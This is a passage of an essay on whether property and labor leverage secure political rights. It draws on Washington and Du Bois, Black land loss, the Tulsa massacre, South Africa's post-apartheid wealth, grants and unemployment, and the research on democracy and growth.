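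In *The Future of the American Negro*, Washington predicted that whoever owned the property and paid the taxes would have the most control over government. Harrington had made a similar claim about land, but his landowners could feed an army, while Washington's property owners would have to rely on their neighbors' goodwill.

Washington wanted Black men to keep voting because he thought nobody could learn self-government without it. He accepted property and education tests for voters if states applied them equally to both races. He also criticized Black men who had grown rich with white Southerners' help but never asked those people for advice about voting. Republican writers would have seen such advice as a sign of dependence, but Washington added that Black men should still vote on principle.

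### Du Bois's reply

Du Bois answered Washington in a chapter of *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903). He supported Washington's work on thrift and industrial training, but objected that Washington was asking Black people to give up political power, civil rights and higher education, at least for the present. Since Washington had begun to advocate this policy, states had taken the vote from Black people and given them an inferior legal status, and Black colleges had lost funding. Du Bois did not think Washington had directly caused these losses, but he had no doubt that Washington's teaching had helped speed them up.

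Du Bois's main objection was that workers and property owners in a competitive economy could not defend their rights without the vote. The chapter doesn't explain this in detail, but a legislature can tax people who can't vote without building them schools, and a sheriff who doesn't need their votes can ignore a mob outside their shops.

The two men also disagreed about the cause of white hostility. Washington thought it was largely a reaction to Black people's poverty and lack of education, so he expected it to fade as they progressed. Du Bois thought prejudice was more often a cause of their condition than a result of it. If he was right, Black people's becoming richer would not end the hostility and might make it worse.

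In 1905 Du Bois and 28 other men founded the Niagara Movement to campaign openly for equal rights. *Niagara's Declaration of Principles*, which he wrote with the newspaper editor William Monroe Trotter, demanded the vote for all men, although two years earlier Du Bois had been willing to accept reasonable voting restrictions that applied to both races. The declaration also counted "the buying of property" as progress and demanded equal economic opportunity, so he was not asking people to choose votes over property.

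Du Bois later gave economic organization much more weight. In 1907 he edited a study of cooperative businesses among Black Americans, and during the Depression he urged Black consumers to build a cooperative economy of their own. In 1934 he left the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which he had helped found, after a dispute over his argument that Black people should strengthen their own institutions even under segregation. He still wanted the vote, but no longer thought campaigning for legal rights was enough. Like the labor republicans, he wanted people to control businesses together, whereas Washington had mainly encouraged individual owners.

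### Washington's secret lawsuits

Washington did not rely entirely on white Southerners' goodwill. By 1899 he was leading a small group that raised money to challenge Louisiana's new voting rules, according to American Heritage's *Uncle Tom?* (1968). A speech he gave in Richmond raised some of that money. The audience included Virginia legislators who were about to adopt a similar law and did not know they were helping to fund the challenge.

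Washington's most important case was in Alabama. In *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon* (2000), the legal scholar Richard Pildes describes how Washington chose and paid the lawyer, wrote in code and swore his contacts to secrecy. The plaintiff, Jackson Giles, had voted in Montgomery for thirty years until the state's 1901 constitution excluded him. Pildes suggests that Giles's job as a janitor in the federal courthouse may have protected him from economic retaliation. If so, he could challenge the state partly because no local employer could fire him.

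Giles asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and more than 5,000 other Black voters. The Court refused by six votes to three in *Giles v. Harris* (1903). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the whole registration system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, the Court could not take part in it by adding another name to the list. He also wrote that if most white people in Alabama were determined to keep Black people from voting, a court order would be "an empty form". In his view, only the state or the political branches of the federal government could provide a remedy. The next year, Congress faced a similar challenge to an election in South Carolina and left the question to the courts.

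Washington did win a smaller victory in 1904. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Booker T. Washington's Secret Litigation Donations* describes a case he supported in which the Supreme Court ordered a new trial for a Black defendant because officials had deliberately kept qualified Black people off the jury.

### Did schools and farms bring political rights?

The best evidence for Washington's economic program comes from schools he helped plan near the end of his life with Julius Rosenwald, the head of the retailer Sears, Roebuck. Rosenwald's fund helped pay for nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South between 1914 and 1931. Aaronson and Mazumder estimate that the schools served about 36 percent of the region's school-age rural Black children.

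In *The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement* (2011), Aaronson and Mazumder found from census data and Second World War enlistment records that the schools raised attendance, literacy and test scores, with the largest gains in the most disadvantaged counties. Rural Black students with access to a Rosenwald school completed over a year more education, according to a passage quoted in the Manhattan Institute's *An Unsung Hero of Black Education*. A 2009 draft of the study estimated that exposure to the schools raised the wages of Black people who stayed in the South by about 35 percent relative to white Southerners.

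The schools also made young Black adults more likely to move north. The draft reports no such effect on school-age Black children or young white adults, which makes it less likely that everyone was leaving these counties. Education may have helped some young Black adults reach places where they could vote, but that meant leaving the white Southerners whose respect Washington had expected them to earn.

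Black landownership grew too. By 1910, according to census figures, more than 200,000 Black farmers in the South, about a quarter of all Black farmers there, owned at least some of their land. By common estimates, Black farmers owned around 15 million acres.

Their political rights shrank over the same period. Pildes reports that Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 730 in 1910. Washington had said that progress would be slow, so a few bad years would not disprove his claim. But just before the Voting Rights Act passed in 1965, seventy years after his Atlanta speech, only 6.7 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered.

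States also disfranchised Black Southerners who had followed Washington's advice. In *R. Volney Riser Discusses Disfranchisement and Anti-Democracy*, the historian describes middle-class Black Southerners who had acquired property, gone to school and paid their taxes. Many seemed astonished that the new laws were aimed at them. The federal government eventually restored their right to vote, through the kind of outside pressure that Washington had expected to fail.

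### Property without protection

Property could also be destroyed. Greenwood, a Black neighborhood of Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 191 businesses, a hospital and a library when white attackers burned 35 blocks of it in 1921. Local police had "deputized" the attackers, according to Epicenter, a Harvard publication. Official records list 39 deaths, but estimates run as high as 300. Brookings' *The true costs of the Tulsa race massacre, 100 years later* argues that white neighbors saw Greenwood's prosperity as a threat, the opposite of the reaction Washington predicted.

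In *After the Burning*, Albright, Cook and colleagues (2025) estimate property losses from the 1921 Tulsa massacre at 2.2 to 3.2 million dollars at the time, or 33 to 47 million in 2020 dollars. They also compared how Black residents' lives changed relative to other residents' after 1921, in Tulsa and in several sets of similar cities. Home ownership, occupational status and children's school enrollment all fell among Black Tulsans. The massacre also raised the share of Black residents who left the city during the 1920s by about 10 percentage points, and people with better jobs were more likely to leave.

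The massacre's effect on home ownership was more than twice as large in 1980, 1990 and 2000 as in 1930 and 1940. The later estimates are harder to interpret because the method attributes to the massacre anything that afterward harmed Black Tulsans in particular, which could include the highway later built through Greenwood.

In *The Enduring Equity Impacts of the Tulsa Race Massacre*, Vachuska (2026) followed individual survivors through census records from 1900 to 1940. Before the massacre, they had been gaining homes and better jobs much faster than Black Americans nationwide. Afterward, their home ownership collapsed, and many ended up in poor neighborhoods in other parts of the country.

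White Tulsans needed Greenwood's labor. Most Black residents worked for white employers, and about a third lived in those employers' servants' quarters. Their usefulness did not prevent the massacre. It is unclear whether voting would have protected them. Black people made up only about 12 percent of Tulsa's population in 1920, too few to elect a city government by themselves, but a government that needed their votes might have controlled its police better.

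Violence can also discourage people who never experience it. Albright and colleagues found that after 1921, Black home ownership and school enrollment fell in counties with closer family ties to Tulsa, which they measured by comparing surnames. The economist Lisa Cook studied the effect on inventors, who had the kind of skill Washington expected white Southerners to reward. Harvard Gazette's *The 1921 Tulsa Race Massacre and Its Enduring Financial Fallout* (2020) reports that Black inventors obtained 726 patents between 1870 and 1940, and that Cook estimated lynchings, riots and other racial violence prevented another 1,100.

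Albright and colleagues describe Cook's result differently, as a reduction in Black patenting of more than 15 percent a year from 1882 to 1940. A constant reduction of 15 percent would mean only about 130 missing patents, so the two figures must measure different things, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Cook argues that people invest less when they doubt the government will protect what they own. In her account, Black Americans believed before 1921 that the federal government would help if they asked, and its failure to act after Tulsa changed their expectations.

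Black farmers lost their land more gradually. By the late 1990s they had lost roughly 90 percent of the acreage they had owned in 1910. The number of farms fell for everyone as agriculture mechanized, but from 1920 to 1997 it fell about 98 percent for Black farmers and about two thirds for white farmers.

Some families sold their land willingly and moved to better jobs, but others lost it through the courts. When an owner died without a will, the land passed to all the heirs jointly, and anyone who bought one heir's share could ask a judge to order the sale of the whole farm. White-run local committees also denied Black farmers federal loans and other help, and in 1999 the government settled a large lawsuit over discrimination in lending. Du Bois's argument fits this part of the history well, because Black farmers had little power over the officials who decided their applications. But land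 loss continued after 1965, so regaining the vote was not enough to stop it.

### What else could Washington have won?

When Washington spoke in Atlanta, Black Southerners had not yet lost the struggle for the vote. Only Mississippi had adopted a new constitution to exclude them, and Pildes notes that about half of Black men still voted in important Southern governors' races in the 1890s. Some white businessmen were willing to accept Black voters for the sake of stability. The House of Representatives overturned Southern elections because of fraud or violence as late as 1900. An open campaign might therefore have slowed disfranchisement, as Du Bois believed.

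But open campaigns achieved little at first. Washington wrote a public letter urging Louisiana's constitutional convention to treat both races equally, and the convention ignored it. The Niagara Movement had only about 170 members in 1906 and lasted a few more years, though it became a model for the much more successful NAACP. According to the publisher's summary of Riser's *Defying Disfranchisement*, the voting-rights lawsuits of 1890 to 1908 failed badly and sometimes made matters worse.

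Washington's approach brought in money. Tuskegee started in 1881 with 17 students and a state grant of $2,000 for teachers' salaries. By 1899 it had 1,200 students and property worth $300,000, mostly thanks to Northern donors. American Heritage argues that if Washington had fought openly in court, white Southerners would have driven him out of the region, and the school would probably have suffered too.

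Washington and Du Bois both wanted Black people to have property and the vote. They disagreed mainly about what was attainable and whether asking for less in public would make white Southerners more generous or encourage them to take more. Given how little federal protection remained, Washington had good reason to accept schools when he could not get votes. His claim that political rights would follow is much harder to defend, and his public patience may have made it easier for other Americans to ignore what Southern states were doing.

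Washington also had something to offer in return. The University of Texas at Austin's *Race and Progressivism* summarizes his aim as making Black workers economically indispensable to white Southerners, who could expect to profit from better-trained workers. People could not make that offer if nobody needed their labor.

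## Political freedom and economic exclusion in South Africa

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule, white-owned mines, farms and factories could not run without Black workers. These workers were as indispensable as Washington had hoped Black workers in the American South would become, and they used that leverage to help end apartheid. Adults of every race have been able to vote since 1994, but most South Africans still own very little, and a third of the labor force is now unemployed. The unemployed are probably the closest any democracy has to a large electorate without labor leverage.

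### How workers helped win the vote

In 1973 about 100,000 workers went on strike around Durban, although the law did not recognize Black workers' unions. The government began to recognize these unions in 1979, partly hoping to control them. Many of them joined the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU) when it formed in 1985. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, was still illegal, so unions could organize openly in ways it could not.

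Strikes did not always work. In 1987 at least 250,000 miners stopped work for three weeks, but the companies dismissed tens of thousands of them and conceded little. In 1992, after constitutional talks broke down, COSATU and the ANC called a two-day general strike that kept about four million people at home, and the talks resumed within months. The political scientist Elisabeth Wood argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000) that years of unrest had hurt business so badly that its leaders preferred a negotiated democracy. Foreign sanctions and the end of the Cold War also pushed the government toward one, so labor leverage was only one cause of the transition.

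COSATU called another general strike in April 1996 to stop the new constitution from giving employers a right to lock workers out. The final text guarantees the right to strike and contains no right to a lockout. Workers had turned some of their actual power into a legal right, but the right to strike is useless to people without jobs.

### What the settlement protected

White South Africans were about 13 percent of the population and had good reason to fear what the majority would do with the vote. South Africa's negotiators limited what a majority could do, which made the kind of coup that Acemoglu and Robinson describe less tempting. Under the constitution, the state may expropriate property only for a public purpose or in the public interest, and must pay "just and equitable" compensation. Changing that clause requires the support of two thirds of the National Assembly and six of the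 nine provinces. The constitution also makes the central bank independent, so a government cannot order it to print money.

Land reform was gradual. A 1913 law had barred Black South Africans from buying land outside reserves that covered about 7 percent of the country. In 1994 the ANC aimed to redistribute 30 percent of farmland within five years, but it relied mainly on buying from willing sellers and fell far short. In the government's 2017 land audit, white people owned 72 percent of individually owned farmland and Black Africans 4 percent. These figures exclude land owned by companies, trusts and the state. Agricultural economists Wandile Sihlobo and Johann Kirsten, who also count private purchases, state purchases and claims settled in cash, estimated in the early 2020s that close to a quarter of formerly white-owned farmland had been part of land reform in some way. But since the late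 2000s the state has usually kept the farms it buys and leased them out, which leaves the farmers dependent on officials.

In 2021 the ANC tried to amend the property clause so that the state could sometimes take land without paying for it. The amendment needed 267 of the 400 votes in the National Assembly, and the ANC had 230 seats. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a party to its left, could have supplied the rest with its 44 seats, but it voted against the amendment because it wanted the state to take custody of all land. The clause survived partly because its opponents disagreed about what should replace it.

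President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an Expropriation Act in January 2025 that works within the existing clause. It allows the state to pay nothing for land where that is just and equitable, for example if the owner has abandoned it or is only waiting for its price to rise. The act could make some land cheaper to acquire, but owners can still go to court, so officials cannot take farms at will.

### Who owns the wealth

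The richest tenth of South Africans own 86 percent of the country's household wealth, according to Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin (2022) in *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993–2017*. The richest 3,500 people own more than the poorest 90 percent combined. The researchers found no sign that wealth inequality had fallen since the end of apartheid. They calculate in *Extreme inequalities* that the richest tenth own 99.8 percent of bonds and shares, so nearly everyone else has to live on wages, public money or help from relatives.

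Ownership has shifted more between races than between classes. In *Racial Inequality and Redistribution in Post-Apartheid South Africa*, Czajka and Gethin (2025) combined surveys, tax records and government budgets to track incomes from the last full year of white rule onward.

| | 1993 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of income before taxes and benefits | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Average white income as a multiple of average Black income | 15.7 | 9.3 |
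| Average white wealth as a multiple of average Black wealth | 35 | 12 |
| Net gain of the poorest half from taxes, benefits and public services, as a share of national income | 9% | 14% |

In 1993 white South Africans owned about six times as much in total as Black South Africans. In 2019 the two groups owned roughly equal amounts, although white people were 7 percent of the population and Black people 82 percent. The gap in ownership between rich and poor stayed almost unchanged after Black South Africans gained the vote, but the gap between the two racial groups narrowed.

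### Where the public money went

People who think the vote achieved a great deal point to public spending. Gethin (2026), in *Who benefits from public services?*, estimates that the poorest half of South Africans use 60 percent of public education and half of public health care. Services are worth three times as much to them as cash benefits, and can account for half the growth in their real incomes since 1993. But a service can be worth less than the government spends on it. In an international test in 2021, 81 percent of South African fourth-graders could not read well enough to understand a simple text.

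Public spending might have grown even without the vote. The white government had already equalized old-age pensions between the races in 1993, when it was trying to keep the peace, and the poorest half were already gaining 9 percent of national income from taxes and spending. *A Better Life for All?* (Kroth, Larcinese and Wehner, 2016) provides the best evidence that votes mattered. About 19 million people gained the vote in 1994, and their share of the population varied by municipality. The paper uses census records and satellite images of lights at night to show that household electrification increased more where that share was larger.

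These places also had the most homes left to connect, and the state electricity company, Eskom, had begun connecting Black neighborhoods before the election. The researchers ran placebo tests to check for such explanations, but their comparison isolates the effect of the vote less well than Fujiwara's study of Brazil's voting machines. Nationally, 58 percent of households used electricity for lighting in 1996 and about 95 percent in 2022. Polity (2025) reports that 1.6 million households still had no access.

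In the early 2000s, the government introduced large cash programs but cut health and education spending by almost as much, so the poorest half's net gain from public money was still only about 10 percent of national income in 2005. Most of the rise to 14 percent came after that, more than a decade after the first free election.

### Why spending changed and ownership did not

Public spending can raise people's incomes every year without making them owners. A family that spends a child grant on food has nothing left to invest, and it cannot sell or borrow against a child's place at a public school. The settlement also made spending much easier to change than ownership. Parliament can raise taxes and grants by a simple majority, but the state has to buy most of the land it wants with money from the same budget that funds schools and clinics.

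Taxes and spending in South Africa now reduce the richest tenth's share of income by about 15 percentage points, at least as much as in many rich countries. This makes South Africa an exception to the Robin Hood paradox, the tendency of more unequal countries to redistribute less. But Czajka and Gethin estimate that the richest tenth still receive about 55 percent of income after taxes and spending, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Because the poorest half own so little, they also depend on voters and officials to renew their gains every year.

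### A richer Black elite

Almost half of the fall in the income gap between white and Black South Africans came from unusually fast income growth among the richest Black people. The real incomes of the richest tenth of Black people tripled between 1993 and 2019, while those of the poorest half rose by 50 percent. Black people made up 24 percent of the top 1 percent of earners by 2019, up from almost none in the early 1990s.

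Black economic empowerment, a set of policies meant to bring Black people into ownership and management, probably contributed to the new elite's success. Since 2003 the law has scored companies on Black ownership, management, training and suppliers, and a good score helps them win government contracts. Many early deals gave shares to people with political connections. Ramaphosa led the miners' union during the 1987 strike and the ANC's team in the constitutional talks, then became one of the country's richest businessmen and later president. Critics argue that white-owned companies offered these deals to give the new governing class a reason to protect existing wealth. If so, the wealthy can capture a democracy by sharing ownership with a few politicians as well as by paying for campaigns. But Czajka and Gethin leave open how much of the new elite's success came from these policies and how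 much from the end of legal discrimination.

A judicial commission concluded in 2022 that President Jacob Zuma had helped the Guptas, a business family, gain influence over state companies and their contracts. American Affairs suggests that the ANC and its allies kept Eskom state-owned partly because this benefited their newly rich supporters.

The new elite also helps to pay for redistribution. The richest tenth of Black people paid 10 percent of all taxes in 1993 and 28 percent in 2019. Throughout this period, taxes and spending moved a net 12 to 13 percent of national income from white to Black people, so the additional help for poor Black people came mainly from richer Black people.

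### Votes without work

In the third quarter of 2026, 33.7 percent of the labor force, or 8.6 million people, were unemployed, according to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026). Another 3.7 million had given up looking for work. Among people aged 15 to 34, the unemployment rate was 47.3 percent. Official figures for 2025 show that about three quarters of the unemployed had been out of work for at least a year. Together, the unemployed and the discouraged number 12.3 million, enough to decide elections, since the ANC came first in the 2024 national election with about 6.5 million votes.

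For 26 years after the first free election, healthy working-age adults could not get a regular cash grant for themselves unless they had paid into unemployment insurance, which covers few people. An official committee recommended a basic income in 2002, and COSATU supported one, but the government refused. Many unemployed people lived on relatives' pensions and child grants, and many still do. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in 2020 as emergency pandemic help, was the first to reach them directly. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, lists the number of recipients and the payment for each main grant.

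| Grant | Recipients, 2006/07 | Recipients, 2026/27 | Monthly payment, 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child support | 7.9 million | 12.3 million | R580 |
| Old age | 2.2 million | 4.2 million | R2,400 |
| Disability | 1.4 million | 1.1 million | R2,400 |
| Social Relief of Distress | none | 8.2 million (projected) | R370 |

Grants now reach 40 percent of South Africans, up from a quarter, but they take up the same 11 percent of government spending as twenty years ago. The unemployed receive the least. Their distress grant is R370 a month (about 20 US dollars), less than half of what the government estimates a person needs for food alone. People on this grant are nearly a third of all recipients but get about an eighth of the money.

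Pensioners cannot strike either, so a lack of labor leverage does not explain why they receive six and a half times as much as people on the distress grant. Cost explains part of the gap. Paying everyone on the distress grant R2,400 a month would cost about R236 billion a year, compared with R290 billion for the whole grant budget. Voters may also think that old people deserve support and that younger people should find jobs, even where there are none. In 2024, the cabinet sent back a draft basic income policy and asked for stronger links to employment.

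The distress grant is also the least secure. The government let it lapse in April 2021, and Ramaphosa announced its return that July, days after riots in which more than 350 people died. The threat of unrest may have helped the unemployed more than their votes had, but the country was also in a severe wave of the pandemic, and local elections were approaching. The government has since extended the grant repeatedly and raised it once, by R20, shortly before the 2024 election. The latest extension, to March 2028, came two weeks before the November 2026 local elections. Budget statements normally come at that time of year, so the timing may be a coincidence.

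Parliament funds the grant year by year, as Damons explains in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026), and the Treasury doubts that the country can afford a permanent replacement. Ramaphosa promised in early 2026 to make the grant permanent, but the finance minister did not mention this in October, according to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026). Instead, the finance minister announced tighter checks on recipients, which the Treasury expects to save R13.1 billion over three years. Howson argues in *SA’s R13bn social grant cuts are arbitrary, cruel and economically short-sighted* (2026) that such checks exclude people who qualify.

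The courts may give the unemployed more than elections have. The constitution promises social assistance to people who cannot support themselves, within the state's available resources. In January 2025 a High Court struck down several rules that keep people off the distress grant and ordered the government to raise it progressively. Between 3 and 13 million more people could qualify if that ruling stands, and the Treasury estimates the yearly cost could double to R74 billion. The government appealed, and by late November 2026 the appeal court had not ruled.

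South Africa's unemployment comes largely from slow growth and poor schooling, and real income per person stagnated between 2009 and 2019. A rich automated economy would have much more to share. But the South African state still relies on taxes from 16.8 million workers, whose unions have sometimes campaigned for the unemployed. If nobody had a job, the unemployed would lose those allies.

### Turnout and support for democracy

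Turnout among eligible adults fell from about 86 percent in 1994 to about 41 percent in the national election of May 2024. The ANC's share of the vote fell from 57.5 percent in 2019 to 40.2 percent, and it lost its majority for the first time. Two parties that want the state to take land without compensation, Zuma's new uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) and the Economic Freedom Fighters, won 24 percent between them. The ANC formed a coalition with the business-friendly Democratic Alliance and several smaller parties instead of with either of them.

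Poor people gained something from the closer contest. In 2018, when the ANC had a majority, it raised value-added tax, a sales tax that falls heavily on poor households. The finance minister proposed another increase in 2025 but withdrew it after the Democratic Alliance and other parties opposed it.

In the 2026 local elections the ANC's support fell to 31 percent, according to Daily Sabah's *South Africa's ANC suffers fresh vote blow as support falls to 31%* (2026). It kept control of 54 of the 213 councils, down from 122 after the 2021 elections. Steyn (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that turnout rose from 46 to 52 percent of registered voters, but that only about 34 percent of all adults voted. These totals do not show how many nonvoters were unemployed.

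Surveys suggest that poor people feel ignored. Two thirds of poor respondents say local councils never listen to ordinary people, compared with 36 percent of those who lack no basic necessities, according to allAfrica's *Ahead of Municipal Elections, South Africans Vent Frustration With Local Government* (2026). The research network Afrobarometer interviewed 1,600 adults in mid-2025 (*South Africa Round 10 summary of results*, 2026). It found that 76 percent of job seekers were dissatisfied with how democracy works, compared with 70 percent of all respondents, so unemployment can explain only part of the discontent.

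Only 49 percent of South Africans preferred democracy to any other form of government, down from 72 percent in 2011, although Afrobarometer notes that the figure has been recovering since 2021. The Citizen's *‘Worrying trends’: Support for democracy declines sharply ahead of local elections* reports that a separate survey for the Electoral Commission put the figure at 36 percent in 2025–26. Support for military rule rose from 28 percent in 2022 to 49 percent in 2025.

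Afrobarometer also asks whether people would give up elections for an unelected government that could impose order and deliver houses and jobs. The share who would was the highest since Afrobarometer first asked in 2006. The question assumes that such a government would deliver, but if it did not, people who had given up elections could not vote it out.

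## Democracy first or development first across countries

South Africans who would give up elections for houses and jobs have some academic support. Several influential scholars have argued that poor countries should build up their economies, courts and ministries before they hold free elections. This debate is about whole countries and their average incomes, which can rise while most people own nothing, so it is only an indirect test of the stakes-first view. But it has produced a lot of data on whether prosperity leads to political voice or political voice leads to prosperity.

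### The case for waiting

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that rich countries were much more likely to be democracies. He thought that wealth, education, industry and cities made conflict over income less bitter, which made losing an election easier to accept. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Samuel Huntington argued that riots and coups follow when people start making political demands faster than parties and ministries can handle them, and that a poor country needs an effective government before it needs a free one.

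The journalist Fareed Zakaria argued in *The Future of Freedom* (2003) that elections without independent courts and secure rights produce "illiberal democracies", whose elected leaders abuse their power. He preferred the path of South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats oversaw growth and the rule of law before allowing free elections. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in *Electing to Fight* (2005) that countries with weak institutions are more prone to war as they democratize, because politicians who suddenly need votes often stir up nationalism. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson later objected that the statistical link between such transitions and war depended on a few conflicts around the collapse of the Ottoman Empire.

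Zakaria was right that many new democracies disappointed. Haggard and Kaufman write in *Democratization During the Third Wave* that many, perhaps most, late twentieth-century transitions led to governments that held elections but tolerated only limited opposition. Such hybrid regimes last almost 15 years on average, according to *The Political U* (2026), so they are not a brief stage on the way to democracy.

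In *How Democracies Emerge* (2007), Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment replied that this approach, called sequencing, overestimates how willing and able autocrats are to lay the foundations for democracy. Sequencing is meant to put newly powerful voters into "a sturdy cage built of laws and institutions" (quoted in Wilson 2012), but an independent court also limits the autocrat who creates it. Carothers thought sequencing mainly helped to postpone democracy indefinitely, and he preferred to introduce political competition gradually.

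South Korea and Taiwan are weak evidence against Carothers, because fear of communism gave their rulers an unusual reason to share the gains from growth, including through land reform. People who agree to wait for the vote face the same problem of credible commitment as people who accept an income in place of it, because both have to trust a ruler's promise.

### Whether wealth creates democracies or preserves them

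Rich countries could be democratic because growth brings down dictatorships, or because democracies that happen to arise in rich countries survive. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tried to distinguish these explanations by following 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They counted how often dictatorships became democracies, and the reverse, at each level of income per person.

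| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Dictatorships that became democracies, per year | Democracies that became dictatorships, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

Democracies became steadily less likely to fall as incomes rose. In the poorest countries they could expect to last eight years. None fell in a country richer than Argentina in 1975, when its income per person was $6,055, or more than $18,000 in today's money. Dictatorships showed no such steady pattern.

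The longer survival of democracies in rich countries could by itself explain why most rich countries are democratic. Suppose dictatorships have a 2 percent chance of becoming democracies each year in rich and poor countries alike, while democracies have a 12.5 percent chance of failing in poor countries and a 0.2 percent chance in rich ones. In the long run, the share of democracies will be 0.02/(0.02 + 0.125), or 14 percent, among poor countries and 91 percent among rich ones.

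The $6,055 threshold has not held. V-Dem, a research institute that rates political systems, judged that Hungary stopped being a democracy in 2018, when it was much richer than that, though other indexes rate it less harshly.

Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, objected that Przeworski and Limongi's data started too late. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were already democracies, so growth might have made them democratic before 1950. Few rich dictatorships remained to study, and the 3.3 percent in the last row of the table reflects a single transition.

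Boix and Stokes therefore extended the data back to 1850. Before 1925, a country's chance of becoming a democracy rose from less than 5 percent a year at an income of $1,000 to more than 20 percent at $3,500. After the Second World War, it rose only from about 1 to 6 percent over a much wider range of incomes. *Democracy, Development and the International System* reports that income alone correctly predicts whether a country is democratic in 91 percent of cases before the First World War, but in only 76 percent after the Second.

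### Comparing countries with their own past

Switzerland and Chad differ in many ways besides income, and any of these differences might explain why only one is a democracy. Economists often deal with this by using country fixed effects, which means comparing each country with its own average over time. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial history.

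*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. It tested whether a country such as Colombia became more democratic as it became richer, rather than whether it was less democratic than the United States. Without fixed effects, 10 percent higher income was associated with a democracy score about 0.007 higher five years later, on a scale from 0 to 1. With fixed effects, the difference fell to 0.001, indistinguishable from zero.

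Fixed effects cannot remove the influence of changes within a country, such as a war or a new religious movement, and they do not show whether income affects democracy or the reverse. They also discard most of the variation in the data, which makes errors in measuring income or democracy matter more. The margin of error around the 2008 estimate just includes the original, larger estimate. But Acemoglu and colleagues also found no positive effect when they used savings rates and the incomes of trading partners to predict changes in a country's income, or when they looked at the whole twentieth century.

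Income and democracy rose together over the past 500 years. Acemoglu and colleagues think that events such as colonization set some countries on a path to both and others on a path to neither. If they are right, we should not expect a country that suddenly becomes rich to become democratic as a result.

Critics of the 2008 study disagree about how income affects democracy. *Income and Democracy. A Comment* argues that the study's method was bound to find no significant effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. *Income and Democracy: Revisiting the Evidence* finds that growth promotes democracy in poor countries but not in rich ones. By contrast, Debowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, find that political rights expand after downturns in poorer countries and after growth in richer ones. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income,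 Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, find that the effect differs between former colonies and other countries.

There is more agreement that wealth helps democracies survive. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues disputed even that in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007). But a 2019 study by Acemoglu and three co-authors found that a country's income had some effect on whether its democracy failed, though none on whether a dictatorship became a democracy.

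### Whether democracy makes countries richer

That study, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), was designed mainly to measure the effect in the other direction, of democracy on growth. It covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. Dictatorships often fall during recessions, so new democracies start with damaged economies, and a simple comparison makes democracy look worse for growth than it is. Acemoglu and colleagues corrected for this by controlling for each country's income in the previous four years.

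"Democracy Does Cause Growth" estimates that democracy adds about 0.79 percent to income per person in its first year. About 96.3 percent of any gain carries over to the next year, when democracy adds another 0.79 percent. The gains eventually level off at 0.79/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent. Two other methods gave similar results. One of them used waves of democratization in neighboring countries to predict when a country would democratize. The benefit was no smaller in poor countries, contrary to what the development-first view would suggest.

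*Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) corrected a known statistical bias in this kind of estimate and found a slightly larger effect, about 25 percent. Later work has mostly reduced the estimate. *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment* shows that the result is sensitive to dropping a few observations. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, allowed democracy's effect to vary by country and found an average effect of 10 percent.

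Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, question a more basic assumption of the 2019 method, that all countries share the same long-run growth rate. If some countries are better placed to use new technology and are also democracies, the method may attribute their faster growth to democracy. Pesaran and Smith kept the 148 countries with enough years of data and let their trends differ. The estimated long-run effect of democracy fell from about 21 percent to between 4 and 6 percent, and they could no longer clearly distinguish it from zero.

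The first-year gain was no smaller in their estimates. In one version it was 0.95 percent, slightly more than before, but only about 84 percent of the gain carried over each year, so the total leveled off at 5.8 percent. The dispute is therefore mainly about how long the gains from democracy last.

None of these estimates suggests that democracy makes countries poorer on average, which weakens the case for postponing it. But they give less reason to hope that rulers will accept democracy for the sake of growth. Acemoglu and colleagues found some evidence that democracies grow faster partly because they provide more schooling and health care, but an owner of machines would gain little from a healthier and better educated public.

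### Growth that does not need people

Several explanations of why growth leads to democracy depend on the economy's need for people. Przeworski and Limongi describe one in which, as industry becomes more complex, "labor processes begin to require the active cooperation of employees". It is harder for a ruler to force an engineer to find a fault that only the engineer understands than to force people to dig a ditch, so an educated workforce gains some independence from the state. *Income, Democracy, and Growth* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which the spread of skills and other productive assets reduces conflicts of interest and makes elites less resistant to democracy.

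A growing middle class also gains influence by paying taxes, and workers gain power when factories bring them together. Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argued in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992) that growth promoted democracy mainly by strengthening the working class and weakening landlords. This could help explain why Boix and Stokes found such a strong effect before 1925, when growth filled factories with workers who could organize. Boix and Stokes did not test that explanation.

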